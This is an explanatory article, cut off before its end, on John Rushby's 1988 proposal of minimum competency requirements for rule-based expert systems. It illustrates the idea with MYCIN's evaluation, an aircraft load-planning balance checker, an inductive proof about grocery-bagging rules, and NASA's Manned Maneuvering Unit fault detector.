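# System Designs That Guarantee Minimum Competence and Safety in Rule-Based Expert Systems

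## Rule-based systems and minimum competency requirements

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a specialised field, such as choosing a drug for an infection or finding a fault in an engine, by applying if-then rules, most of which its builders take from human experts. It is a type of knowledge-based system, which keeps its knowledge of a field in an explicit store, separate from the program that reasons with it. Both names came into general use about 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter on the origins of MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford University. By the late 1980s organisations were using expert systems in everyday operations, but there was no settled way of establishing that the systems were fit for such use.

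John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (1988) for NASA, which was interested in expert systems as cockpit aids for airline pilots. He proposed what he called a minimum competency requirement, a precise statement of how badly a system may perform, written separately from any statement of how well it should perform. The separation matters because a system can do well on average and still fail disastrously on a case that nobody tested.

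### How a rule base produces an answer

A rule-based system has three basic parts. The rule base holds the if-then rules. The working memory holds the facts about the case in hand. The inference engine is the program that decides which rules apply and carries them out. An invented adviser for a pilot, with only three rules, is enough to show how they work together:

- Rule 1: IF oil pressure is low, THEN advise checking the pressure sensor.
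- Rule 2: IF oil pressure is low AND oil temperature is above 120 °C, THEN conclude that the engine is losing oil.
- Rule 3: IF the engine is losing oil, THEN advise shutting the engine down.

Suppose the working memory contains two facts: oil pressure is low, and oil temperature is 125 °C. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule. Rules 1 and 2 match, but Rule 3 does not, because the working memory does not yet contain a fact about oil loss. The engine can fire only one rule at a time, so it needs a method, called conflict resolution, for choosing among the rules that match.

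The same rules and facts can produce different advice, depending on how the inference engine chooses which rule to fire. One that fires the first matching rule in written order, and stops as soon as it has advice to give, fires Rule 1, and the pilot reads that the sensor needs checking. An inference engine that picks the matching rule with the most conditions fires Rule 2, which adds "the engine is losing oil" to the working memory. On the next cycle, Rules 1 and 3 both match, with one condition each. If the inference engine breaks ties in favour of the newest fact, it fires Rule 3, and the pilot reads that the engine should be shut down.

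An inference engine can also work in the opposite direction, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for facts to support it. MYCIN worked mainly in this way, and its rules included a measure of strength. The University of Hong Kong page *MYCIN* reproduces Rule 050, which concludes with a strength of 0.7 that the organism is bacteroides if three conditions are met: the infection is a primary infection of the bloodstream, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the gut is the suspected point of entry.

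### Why such systems were hard to trust

Rushby traced the unreliability of rule-based systems to how people developed them, their dependence on a store of elicited knowledge, the unpredictable choices of their inference engines, and the shortcuts those engines used.

Developers usually worked without a precise specification. They built a prototype, showed it to an expert, and adjusted it until it seemed to work. Without a specification, nobody can say for certain whether a given output is a failure. Rushby pointed out that almost any output may look reasonable at first, and that the error may be discovered only when a pathologist performs an autopsy or a mechanic strips down the engine. He also quoted two engineers, Green and Keyes, on the resulting vicious circle, in which customers did not demand verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because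 customers did not demand it.

Builders developed the rules by trial and error, adding one whenever they met a case that the existing rules did not handle. The experts they questioned often could not report accurately how they reached their judgements. The resulting rules had gaps and contradictions, and contradictions can be hard to see. One of Rushby's examples includes these four rules: if P or Q, then A; if Q or R, then B; if A, then D; if B, then not D. If Q is true, the system derives both D and not D, but most checking tools of the time would not detect this because they compared rules in pairs, and no two of these rules conflict by their tests.

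Later tools could find contradictions of this kind. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's survey of North American work, describes KB-Reducer, an AT&T Bell Laboratories program that works out every minimal combination of inputs leading to each conclusion. It can therefore detect when inputs lead to an impermissible pair of conclusions, however many rules lie in between. But the method assumes an inference engine with no conflict resolution, in which any rule whose conditions hold may fire. The analysis is only approximate for an engine that selects among those rules.

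Small changes in input could also produce very different outputs. In the three-rule adviser, with the engine that prefers rules with more conditions, an oil temperature of 121 °C leads to a shutdown and one of 119 °C to a sensor check. Some jumps are right, since similar symptoms can have different causes, but they mean that good behaviour on one case is only weak evidence of good behaviour on similar cases. Rushby recommended varying the test cases systematically to look for such jumps. Systematic variation does not always reveal a problem. When MYCIN's developers varied the strengths attached to its rules, they found that the exact values made little difference.

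Finally, the inference engines departed from the logic that the rules seemed to express. Rushby's example was Prolog, a programming language that resembles formal logic and shares much with rule-based systems. Its interpreters left out the "occurs check", a test that stops a variable from being matched with an expression containing that variable. The omission saves time but lets an interpreter derive conclusions that do not follow. Prolog also has an instruction called "cut", which makes the interpreter abandon alternatives it has not yet tried. Someone who reads the rules as plain logical statements may therefore wrongly predict the system's answer.

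### Three kinds of requirement

Rushby separated the parts of a specification that have to be vague from the parts that do not. Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, including the format of the system's inputs and outputs, its speed, and the explanations it must offer. He saw no reason for these to be less rigorous than the requirements for ordinary software. Competency requirements cover the system's knowledge and skill, and he accepted some vagueness in them. "Diagnose faults in this machine as well as the factory's experts do" is a reasonable goal, but it gives a tester little to measure against.

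He then divided competency requirements into two kinds. A desired competency requirement describes how well the system should perform, usually relative to human experts. It is normally a claim about an average, or about the share of cases the system gets right. A minimum competency requirement describes how badly the system may perform. It requires that, for every input $x$ that can occur, the output $f(x)$ lie in a set $A(x)$ of tolerable outputs, so a single exception violates it.

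Minimum competency requirements make the stricter claim, but Rushby explained that they can be easier to write down because people can often recognise a valid solution without being able to recognise the best one. In a plan for loading an aircraft, for example, balance is far easier to check than efficiency. He expressed only "some hope" that minimum requirements could "sometimes" be defined precisely, especially in optimisation problems.

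Rushby also applied the distinction to deployment. He believed that the use of AI software in serious applications might depend less on informal evidence of how well it performs than on formal guarantees of how badly it can perform. His workshop paper of the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), explains that some failures have consequences out of all proportion to the benefits of normal operation. His later survey, *Critical System Properties* (1993), uses the established terms "benign" for failures whose harm is about as large as the benefits of normal operation, and "catastrophic" for those whose harm is incomparably larger. For example, a system that gains 1 unit in each of 999 cases and loses 10,000 units in the thousandth is right 99.9% of the time but loses about 9 units per case on average. If the loss were a crashed airliner, few people would accept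 weighing it against the benefits in this way.

### The MYCIN evaluation

The best-known test of an expert system from this period shows that average performance is a poor guide to worst-case performance. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with human prescribers on ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis. The task was to choose antimicrobial drugs before anyone had identified the organism. Eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) wrote prescriptions from the same case summaries given to MYCIN. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that a computer had produced some of them.

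The raters accepted MYCIN's prescriptions in 52 of 80 ratings (65%), and no human prescriber did better than 62.5%. A majority of the raters accepted MYCIN's choice in seven of the ten cases. Yu and colleagues also counted the cases in which a prescription failed to cover a treatable organism, which is closer to a minimum requirement.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
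|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

The highest-rated specialist missed a treatable infection, while the lowest-rated specialist missed none. The treating physicians also missed none, but they did so by prescribing broadly. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Doctors can stop a redundant drug once the laboratory has identified the organism, but until then extra drugs increase the risk of toxic effects and of superinfection, a further infection that takes hold during treatment. The average ratings did not reflect this added risk, since the treating physicians' 57.5% was slightly above the faculty specialists' mean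 of 55.5%.

MYCIN's lack of failures in ten cases is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system guarantees minimum competence. If a system fails on a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in ten independent cases is $(1-p)^{10}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 26%. This calculation assumes a random sample, but a physician chose the ten cases for difficulty and variety. Yu and colleagues mention that tests on several hundred more cases confirmed the program's competence, but they don't give the number of failures. Nor could anyone have enforced the requirement to "cover every treatable organism" at the bedside, because the organism became known only later. In medicine, even a precise minimum requirement may be impossible to check when the advice is given.

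Developers at the time normally tested systems on small samples. R1, a program that configured VAX computers, went into routine use after its developers had tried it on 50 customer orders. They simply used the most recent orders at each round of testing, and many were trivial. A year later a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Rushby observed that developers use such tests to show that a system can work well, when it is more useful to find out how often it works badly.

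### Safety, liveness and the fail-safe state

Rushby expected minimum competency requirements to have much in common with safety specifications. Computer scientists define a safety property as a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property as a requirement that something needed eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. The system violates a safety property if the north-south and east-west lights are green together, and a liveness property if a light stays red forever. An observer can see two green lights at a definite moment, but a driver at a red light cannot tell, however long the wait, that it will never change.

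To prove a safety property, engineers usually look for an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and after every step the system can take. If the invariant rules out an unsafe event, that event cannot occur, however long the system runs. Lockheed's EVA, a set of rule-base checking tools developed from 1986 to 1993, included a component for proving invariants. By the time of Preece's survey, nobody inside or outside the company was using it.

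Prohibitions alone make a poor specification, because a system can satisfy all of them by doing nothing. The lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* give this as the reason for having liveness properties. Without its three rules, the engine adviser would never again tell a pilot to shut down a healthy engine, but it would also give no advice at all. A load planner that leaves every aircraft empty likewise violates no prohibitions.

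The newsletter Computer Things classes "respond within 100 milliseconds" as a safety property, which is formally right because a missed deadline is a bad event at a definite moment. A system that does nothing satisfies requirements that forbid actions, but it violates this one. A designer can therefore require progress through either a liveness property or a time limit, which is more useful in a cockpit.

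Minimum competency requirements must call for useful output as well as list forbidden outputs. Rushby included such a requirement, called completeness, under which every input should produce some output. He knew the objection that human experts are neither complete nor consistent, so a program modelled on them should not have to be. He accepted this argument for research but rejected it for systems that advise pilots in emergencies. He saw a drawback in his position, which was that the software with the strictest requirements would have to behave least like AI.

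How much output a minimum competency requirement must specify depends on whether the system has a fail-safe state, which is a condition it can always enter and in which doing nothing more causes no harm. A train standing at a red signal is in such a state. Burns and Wellings (2001) distinguish fail-safe behaviour, in which a system keeps its integrity but halts temporarily, from graceful degradation, in which it continues with reduced performance, and full fault tolerance, in which it continues for a time with no significant loss. They add that most safety-critical systems need full fault tolerance. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, although a part of it may have a safe position; Rushby describes a control surface that locks in neutral when its control signals disagree. In medicine, withholding advice may not be safe. One of the failures in the MYCIN study was a case of meningococcal meningitis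 for which a prescriber ordered no antimicrobial drug.

### From requirement to structure

Writing down a requirement does not ensure that a system meets it, so one of Rushby's longer-term research recommendations was to investigate "system structures to guarantee certain minimum competency (safety) requirements." He did not specify the structures, but engineers have since tried several.

A separate checker can examine each answer before anyone acts on it. Developers can prove in advance that no sequence of rule firings will break a stated condition. A model of the machine, or a simpler fallback procedure, can take over when the rules yield no acceptable answer. A second channel, built from its own safety specification, can block unsafe commands. Designers can write safety rules that apply to the system's own recommendations. Software can block an unsafe order from a human user. Formal rules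 can check the output of a language model, which has no rule base to inspect.

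## An aircraft load planner and a grocery-bagging program: checking answers and proving rules

Rushby's clearest example of a minimum competency requirement came from his own institute, SRI International, which developed the Automated Air Load Planning System (AALPS) in the 1980s. AALPS is a knowledge-based system that plans how to fit an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment into transport aircraft. Its knowledge came from loadmasters, the crew members responsible for an aircraft's cargo. Anderson and Ortiz (1987) described the system in *AALPS A Knowledge-Based System for Aircraft Loading*, published in the magazine *IEEE Expert*.

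Richardson, Labbé and colleagues report in *Transport Aircraft Loading and Balancing System* that a user could ask AALPS for a complete plan, change an existing plan, or have the system check the user's own. They built a similar planner, TALBAS, for the Canadian Forces' C-130 Hercules. They explain that the best plan is hard to identify, partly because goals differ between flights. Planners want to use as much of the aircraft's space as possible on a long-distance supply flight, allow quick loading and unloading on a tactical flight, and leave room between items for the parachute cables on an airdrop. Even with a single goal, such as using the fewest aircraft, the task closely resembles bin packing, the problem of fitting objects into as few containers as possible. Nobody has found a method for bin packing that is both exact and fast on large cases, so TALBAS uses loadmasters' rules of thumb,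 one of which puts 60% of the load's weight at the front of the aircraft and 40% at the rear.

However, anyone who has the plan can calculate the aircraft's balance from it. Rushby's minimum competency requirement for AALPS was that the aircraft's trim must stay within certain limits at every stage of unloading in flight. This matters in an airdrop because heavy equipment moves inside the aircraft and then leaves it. Rushby suggested that a separate program could examine each plan and calculate the centre of gravity at every stage. Such a program is not a documented part of AALPS, whose own checking function belonged to the same system that produced the plans.

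### Checking a plan stage by stage

If item $i$ weighs $w_i$ and stands $x_i$ inches behind a fixed reference line, the centre of gravity lies at

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

*Basics of Aircraft Load Planning*, a chapter of a US Army manual, teaches planners to do this sum by hand before they use any software. In one example, the cargo on a C-141B transport balances at 940 inches. A 50,000 lb load must balance between 880 and 950 inches, so the plan is acceptable.

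That calculation describes cargo at rest, but an airdrop needs one for each stage of unloading. In an invented example, an aircraft weighs 80,000 lb and balances at 900 inches when empty. It carries three 10,000 lb vehicles, at 700, 900 and 1,100 inches. The crew can control it safely as long as the centre of gravity of aircraft and cargo together lies between 880 and 920 inches. Starting with the rearmost, each vehicle rolls back to the edge of the ramp, at 1,400 inches, and drops.

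| Stage | Total weight (lb) | Centre of gravity (in) | Within 880–920? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles at rest | 110,000 | 900.0 | Yes |
| Rear vehicle at the ramp edge | 110,000 | 927.3 | No |
| Rear vehicle gone | 100,000 | 880.0 | Yes, just |
| Middle vehicle at the ramp edge | 100,000 | 930.0 | No |
| Middle vehicle gone | 90,000 | 877.8 | No |
| Front vehicle at the ramp edge | 90,000 | 955.6 | No |
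| All vehicles gone | 80,000 | 900.0 | Yes |

The aircraft is balanced at rest. When the rear vehicle reaches the ramp edge, the weights multiplied by their positions total 102,000,000 inch-pounds. Dividing by the total weight of 110,000 lb puts the center of gravity at 927.3 inches, so the checker rejects the plan. A checker that tested only the fully loaded and empty aircraft would have accepted it.

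The checker only needs to examine the two ends of each roll. While one vehicle rolls backward, the centre of gravity moves steadily backward too, so if it is within the limits at both ends, it is within them all the way. For $n$ vehicles dropped one at a time, the checker needs $2n+1$ calculations, or 41 for 20 vehicles. A planner has to search for a good order among the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ in which those 20 vehicles can stand in line. Checking a plan can therefore be practical even where finding the best one is impractical.

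### When no plan passes

Rearranging the three vehicles would not help. Whichever vehicle leaves last must stand at the ramp edge of an otherwise empty aircraft, which puts the centre of gravity at 955.6 inches. To pass, the last item out could weigh no more than about 3,300 lb. A planner that tried another arrangement after each rejection would run out of arrangements without finding a usable plan for the crew.

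The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when every plan fails. TALBAS has one set of rules for drafting a plan and another for repairing it. If the draft is out of balance or breaks another constraint, the system first tries sliding the cargo along the floor, if there is space, and then rearranging it. When it has no more arrangements to try, it stops and warns the user that no valid plan exists for that combination of items. For the invented airdrop, a useful warning would also include which stage failed and by how much, since people need this to choose a remedy. They might land the aircraft and unload it, replace the vehicles with lighter items, or use a different aircraft.

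Load planning has a fail-safe state because it takes place before take-off. An aircraft that stays on the ground for lack of a plan delivers nothing, but nobody is in danger. Designers can therefore count a refusal, with its reason, as a tolerable output. If $f(x)$ is the proposed plan, $A(x)$ the set of tolerable outputs and $r$ the refusal, the checked system produces

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) \in A(x) \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

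The system's output always lies in $A(x)$, however bad the rules behind $f$ are. But the guarantee does not limit how often the system refuses.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's rules, so it still holds when they change. *Automated air load planning* (Heidelberg, Parnell and Ames, 1998) describes a new packing algorithm that AALPS came to use worldwide. A separate balance checker could have stayed in service unaltered through such a change, but a proof that the old algorithm produced only balanced plans would not have applied to the new one.

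### What the checker takes on trust

The checker can approve an unsafe plan if it receives wrong weights or positions. Suppose the last item to leave the invented aircraft is a pallet listed at 3,000 lb. When the pallet reaches the ramp edge, the calculated centre of gravity is at 918.1 inches, and the plan passes. If the pallet really weighs 4,000 lb, the true figure is 923.8 inches, and the plan is unsafe. To prevent such errors, the Army manual tells planners to use the scale weight of each item in an actual airlift, never the weight printed in a reference book. It also describes AALPS's plans as a "first cut" that planners can edit, and it makes the aircraft's loadmaster the final authority on loading problems. *DTR Part III App I*, a later US Defense Department document, reports that the Air Force certified AALPS's plans as "flyable", but certification would not correct a wrong weight.

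A checker can also contain the same mistakes as the planner. In TALBAS, one module computes the centre of gravity for both the system's plans and its users' plans. If its programmers had entered the wrong position for part of the cargo floor, the system would have drafted an unbalanced plan and then approved it. This is a common-cause failure, in which two components fail together for the same reason. A second program protects against this only if its programmers work from the aircraft's documentation and do not copy the planner's data and formulas.

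It helps if the checker is much simpler than the system it checks, as the balance formula is. Not every checker is so simple. *Loads-N-Limits and Release-N-Sequence* describes two modules that check an aircraft's weapons load and the order in which the crew plans to release the weapons. Both modules are rule-based, so they can have the same gaps and contradictions as any other rule base, and somebody has to verify them too.

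Checkers can also wrongly reject valid plans, as happened with ICODES, the US military's load-planning system for air, sea and rail, which has more than 20,000 users according to Tapestry Solutions (2025). Sena reports in *Fairchild Airman finds error in ICODES, increasing mission efficiency* that in 2018 Staff Sergeant Daniel Clanton found the system rejecting cargo that did fit into a KC-135 tanker aircraft. Its measuring algorithm did not account for the equipment that lets crews move cargo along the cabin. Clanton noticed the error because the aircraft's technical order permitted the loads. Until then his unit had sent the rejected equipment by other means, and the correction saved about 1,200 dollars each time the equipment had to travel. People who want their cargo moved have a reason to question a mistaken rejection, but a mistaken approval gives nobody a reason to check again before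 take-off.

### Proving the bagging rules

A checker examines plans one at a time. Rushby thought it might also be possible to prove mathematically, before AALPS went into use, that it could never produce a plan that broke the balance limits. He saw such proofs as expensive, and recommended using them for critical properties and not for everything a program does. He did not attempt one for AALPS. He demonstrated the method on a toy expert system by the computer scientist Patrick Winston, which bags groceries in a supermarket, and he selected three of its rules:

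- B4: when bagging large items, put a large item in an empty bag or a bag with large items, provided the bag is not full.
- B8: when bagging medium items, put a medium item in an empty bag or a bag with medium items, provided the bag is not full.
- B12: when bagging small items, put a small item in any bag that is not full.

Winston had not defined "full", so Rushby defined a full bag as one that holds 6 large items, 12 medium items, 24 small items, or a mixture that takes up the same room. He also assumed that the heaviest large item weighs 4 lb, the heaviest medium and small items weigh 2 lb each, and a bag may break if it holds 30 lb or more. The minimum competency requirement is that no bag reaches 30 lb.

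Testing could not settle whether the rules meet it. The store sells six products, so there are $6^r$ possible orders of $r$ items, and for orders of up to 100 items the total is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{100} 6^r \approx 7.8 \times 10^{77}.$$

This figure counts each sequence of the same groceries as a separate case. If the sequence didn't matter, there would be only about 1.7 billion cases, and a modern computer could test them all. But the sequence may well affect what an inference engine does, and even testing every order of up to 100 items would not cover a customer who buys 101.

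Rushby used induction instead. His invariant was that every bag weighs less than 30 lb. It holds at the start, when all the bags are empty. He then assumed that it holds at an arbitrary later moment and asked whether firing any one rule could make it false. If no rule can, the invariant always holds, for orders of any size.

Rules B4 and B8 are both safe. Rule B4 adds a large item only to a bag that holds fewer than 6 large items. Such a bag weighs at most $5 \times 4 = 20$ lb, so the new item brings it to at most 24 lb. Rule B8 adds a medium item only to a bag that holds fewer than 12 medium items. Such a bag weighs at most $11 \times 2 = 22$ lb, so the new item also brings it to at most 24 lb.

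Rule B12 is not, because a bag with 14 small items can weigh 28 lb and still be far from full, so the rule may add a fifteenth item and bring the bag to 30 lb. The mistake is that "full" refers to room, not weight. A small item takes up half as much room as a medium one but can weigh just as much, so a bag could hold 48 lb of small items before it counted as full.

When a step of an inductive proof fails, the program is not necessarily unsafe, because it may never be able to reach the dangerous situation. In this case, the program can reach it. The only small product in Winston's store is a jar called Glop, and if a customer buys fifteen 2 lb jars, the program may put them all in the same bag.

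The steps that succeeded depend on how one reads the rules. Rushby took "a bag with large items" to mean a bag that holds only large items. If it meant a bag with at least one large item, the argument for B4 would fail, because one large item and 12 small ones can weigh 28 lb, and another large item would bring the total to 32 lb. The proof would then need a second invariant, that the program finishes with the large items before it bags any small ones. Proofs about rules often need such additional invariants.

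A great advantage of the method is that it does not rely on conflict resolution. Rushby examines each rule separately in every safe situation, so the result, unlike the advice of the pilot's adviser, does not depend on which matching rule the engine fires. When developers add a rule, they need to examine only that rule, as long as the invariant stays the same.

### Correcting the rule or blocking the placement

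Rushby saw two remedies, getting stronger bags or adding another condition to B12. The obvious condition, a limit of 14 small items per bag, is not enough because B12 also adds small items to bags that already hold other things. For example, four large items can weigh 16 lb, and seven small items add 14 lb, so the bag reaches 30 lb while it still has room.

The condition has to refer to weight. Suppose that a bag already holds $L$ large, $M$ medium and $S$ small items, and that the program knows only the maximum weight for each size. B12 should then fire only if

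$$4L + 2M + 2S + 2 < 30,$$

where the last 2 on the left is the new item. With this condition the proof for B12 is immediate, because the rule can fire only when the bag will still weigh less than 30 lb afterwards.

Developers can instead leave B12 as it is and place a checker between the rules and the bags. The checker works out what a bag would weigh after each proposed placement and blocks any placement that would bring it to 30 lb. Developers then have to prove only that the checker is correct and that no item can reach a bag without passing it. They need not prove anything about B4, B8, B12 or any rule added later.

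Both repairs protect the bags, but they handle the fifteenth jar of Glop differently. The corrected rule includes weight among its conditions, so it no longer matches the heavy bag, and the inference engine looks for another bag with room. With the checker, the uncorrected rule still matches the heavy bag, so the engine proposes the placement and the checker blocks it. Since the working memory has not changed, the engine may propose the same placement again. The program either repeats this forever or stops with the jar still on the counter. In both cases, it meets the safety property but does not finish bagging the groceries.

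A fallback that puts the item in a new bag whenever the checker blocks a placement solves this problem. No single item weighs close to 30 lb, so an empty bag can always take it, and the program places every item after at most one blocked attempt. If the bags run out, the program has to call an assistant. The corrected rule needs the same provision for when every open bag is close to its limit.

The proof also depends on its assumptions about the groceries. Suppose the store begins to sell a large item that weighs 5 lb instead of 4. Rule B4, which the proof had cleared, still allows six large items in a bag, but six of the new ones weigh 30 lb and can break it. Rushby's reasoning about B4 is still valid, but one of its premises is now false. A checker that uses the same outdated list of weights calculates 24 lb and approves the sixth item, while one that weighs the bag and the item on a scale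 gets 30 lb and blocks it. Measuring the weight protects both the bags and the aircraft against an error that calculation alone cannot reveal.

The proof also depends on two premises that are easy to overlook. Rushby assumed that only his three rules could change the contents of a bag, which would not be true if customers helped with the packing. He also assumed that the inference engine carries out the rules as written. He considered this a serious obstacle in 1988, because developers of expert-system software had paid little or no attention to giving their rule languages a precise mathematical meaning. He pointed to OBJ, a programming language founded on a standard logic, as an example of what they could have done. A checker that controls what goes into the bags avoids this difficulty, because it responds to the engine's actual proposals.

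### Systems without an independent test

Both a load plan and a bag of groceries can be tested against a list of conditions. In *Formal verification of AI software*, Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) identified constraint satisfaction as one of two formal ways to specify expert systems, each for a different class of system. A constraint states a relation that must hold, but not how to achieve it. Rushby had earlier given the example of temperature conversion, where the single equation $C = (F - 32) \times 5/9$ lets a constraint solver convert in either direction. For an airdrop, the constraints would cover the total weight, the gaps for parachute cables and the centre of gravity at each stage. Developers can try to prove that the rules' answers satisfy these constraints, and can use the same constraints in a checker that tests each answer. The other way to specify a system was model inversion,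 which suits problems such as fault diagnosis, where a system reasons backward from observed symptoms to a cause.

Often no such list can be written for a classification task. Rushby's example was a system that decides whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Everything its builders know about telling the two apart is already in the rule base, so they have no independent description of a right answer to prove the rules against. They could build a second classifier to check the first, but if it were based on the same knowledge, it would tend to make the same mistakes.

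Developers may still be able to write a partial requirement, which covers only some of the possible inputs. Rushby proposed that if an aircraft has locked its fire-control radar on you, the system must classify it as hostile, regardless of other evidence. The set of tolerable outputs $A(x)$ then contains only "hostile" during a radar lock, and both "hostile" and "friendly" otherwise. Developers could try to prove that no combination of rules leads to "friendly" during a lock. They could also add a very small checker that changes the answer to "hostile" whenever it detects a lock. This checker needs no separate fallback, because the requirement determines the answer.

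To illustrate the danger, Rushby cited, without vouching for it, a claim that radar on British ships in the Falklands War failed to classify incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because their radar signature identified them as belonging to France, a NATO ally. If the claim is true, evidence of the missiles' origin outweighed the fact that they were attacking.

The radar-lock rule gives no protection against a hostile aircraft that has not yet locked its radar, and a program that called every aircraft hostile would satisfy it. To protect friendly aircraft, the developers would need another requirement, perhaps that the system must never label an aircraft hostile if it transmits a valid identification code. The two requirements conflict when a friendly pilot locks on by mistake. No output satisfies both, so someone has to decide before the system goes into service which one takes priority.

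Requirements can also apply to the facts a system holds while it is still working towards an answer. In Rushby's example, the system must never classify a radar track as both a ship and a plane, even for a moment. Developers could prove this by induction, as with the weight of the bags, without knowing what any particular track really was. However, a system that consistently mistook ships for planes would still meet the requirement.

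## NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit: evaluation of a rule-based fault detector

After working with a toy set of grocery rules, Rushby tried his proposals on a program that engineers had written for a serious purpose. It was a NASA prototype for finding faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters that astronauts flew from the Space Shuttle in 1984. In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) found that the prototype mostly behaved correctly, but only because its rules happened to be in a helpful order in the file. Because of this dependence on order, they could not prove that it followed the right procedure.

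### The backpack and its two control units

The backpack has 24 thrusters that release nitrogen gas. The pilot uses one hand controller to move in a straight line and another to rotate. Automatic attitude hold, which relies on gyroscopes, can also command rotations to keep the pilot facing the same way. Two control units, A and B, convert these commands into signals that open the thruster valves. Both units share control of the thrusters in primary mode, while one unit works alone in backup mode.

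When something went wrong, the pilot had to find the faulty unit by hand, starting with one picked at random. After a second failure the pilot would have to call for rescue by the Shuttle. Manual diagnosis limited how NASA could use the backpack, so engineers at McDonnell Douglas wrote a program to investigate whether AI could take over the task. They used CLIPS, a rule language from NASA's Johnson Space Center. Its version 4.3 had more than 2,500 users, according to *CLIPS*, an overview of the language. The prototype has 104 rules:

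- 73 rules hold the correct thruster settings for each command in each mode.
- 14 rules handle recovery after a control unit fails.
- 7 rules test the gas tanks and thrusters.
- 10 rules print messages and run demonstrations.

Rushby and Crow concentrated on the control units, because the tests of tanks and thrusters were rudimentary and only partly finished.

One of the 73 rules covers a positive pitch command, which tips the pilot about a sideways axis. In primary mode, control unit A should respond by opening thrusters B1 and F3 and no others. The rule checks for errors when both control units are on and positive pitch is the only command. If B1 or F3 is off, or any other thruster on side A is on, the rule records a failure and names unit A as the suspect. If the thrusters are correct, no testing rule fires, and the program treats the absence of a failure as a pass.

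After a failure in primary mode, the program follows a fixed procedure:

1. Switch off the other unit and test the suspect alone in backup mode.
2. Test the other unit alone in backup mode.
3. If both pass, use the one that did not show the original failure. If only one passes, use that one. If neither passes, call for help.

### Diagnosis by model inversion

To detect a fault, the program needs to know what a healthy control unit would do. Rushby and Crow described the unit as a function of six inputs: the movement command, the rotation command, the gyroscope command, the unit's mode, and two settings that show whether attitude hold and the gyroscopes are on. Let $f(x)$ be the set of thrusters that a healthy unit opens for inputs $x$, and let $y$ be the set that is actually open. The diagnostic rule is

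$$y \neq f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the unit is faulty in its current mode.}$$

This is model inversion. The forward model is a table from NASA's documentation that shows which thrusters should open for given inputs if the backpack is healthy. The diagnosis works backward from the thrusters that did open to infer whether the backpack is healthy.

If the table is right, a mismatch is strong evidence of a fault, but a match is much weaker evidence that the unit is healthy. Suppose a defect in unit A holds thruster F3 open all the time. A positive pitch command calls for B1 and F3, so the unit passes, and the defect shows only when the pilot gives a different command. The prototype nevertheless declares a unit good in backup mode after a single test. Rushby and Crow thought it might be better to keep using a unit and watch it until it showed positive evidence of a fault, but the prototype does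 not monitor the thrusters continuously.

Model inversion also misses faults in parts that the model leaves out. If gas leaks from a tank, it may push the backpack sideways, and attitude hold will fire thrusters to counter the push. Both control units are then working correctly, so their outputs match the table. Finding the leak requires separately comparing the expected and actual drop in tank pressure.

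### Four minimum competency requirements

Rushby and Crow proposed four minimum competency requirements for any system that detects faults and recovers from them:

1. Faults in a stated class must not go undetected. (Liveness)
2. The system must not report faults that do not exist. (Safety)
3. Recovery must leave the equipment in a working, or at least safe, configuration. (Liveness)
4. The process of diagnosis and recovery must never itself put the equipment into an unsafe state. (Safety)

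Neither liveness requirement sets a deadline. A program that takes an hour to find a stuck thruster still meets the detection requirement, even though the pilot may be far from the Shuttle by then. Both requirements would need time limits for real use.

**Detecting faults.** To judge whether the prototype detects all faults, someone must first define which faults count. Engineers usually do this with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences. *Independent Orbiter Assessment (IOA)* describes such an analysis of the backpack's hardware, but Rushby and Crow had none in their documentation. They therefore asked only that the program detect every real fault that has a counterpart in its simplified model, meaning cases where a control unit opens the wrong thrusters for a given command. They judged the model adequate for this, but errors in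 the rules caused the program to miss some of these faults.

To avoid false alarms, every fault in the model should correspond to a fault in the real device, which is harder to ensure when the model is a simplification. During attitude hold, for example, the real backpack may pulse its thrusters for 10.6 milliseconds three times a second, so they are open only about 3% of the time. A program that took a reading between pulses would detect a gyroscope command with no open thruster and report a fault in a healthy unit. This exact problem could not arise, because the real gyroscopes are inside the control units and the prototype's assumed monitoring point did not exist. But a designer who connected the program to real equipment would have to decide how often to sample and how many mismatches count as a failure.

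The prototype meets the requirement to recover to a working configuration if one accepts its fault test, because it leaves a unit in use only if that unit has passed the test.

The program runs its backup tests in a risky order. When unit A fails in primary mode, the program tests A again in backup mode before it tries B. This makes sense only if A's two modes usually fail independently. NASA's documentation specified full operation after one failure but not after two, and Rushby and Crow inferred that a unit that had failed in primary mode would almost certainly fail in backup mode too. The program would therefore give control of the thrusters to a unit that was probably faulty, endangering the astronaut. It would be safer to switch to B's backup mode at once and try A again only if B fails, because the suspect unit would then fire no more thrusters if B is healthy.

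### Faults reported as correct operation

Rushby and Crow divided the possible inputs into eleven classes, according to how many commands the control units received and which units were healthy in which mode. They then wrote a program to generate test cases and ran thousands of them. The prototype misbehaved in four of the eleven classes.

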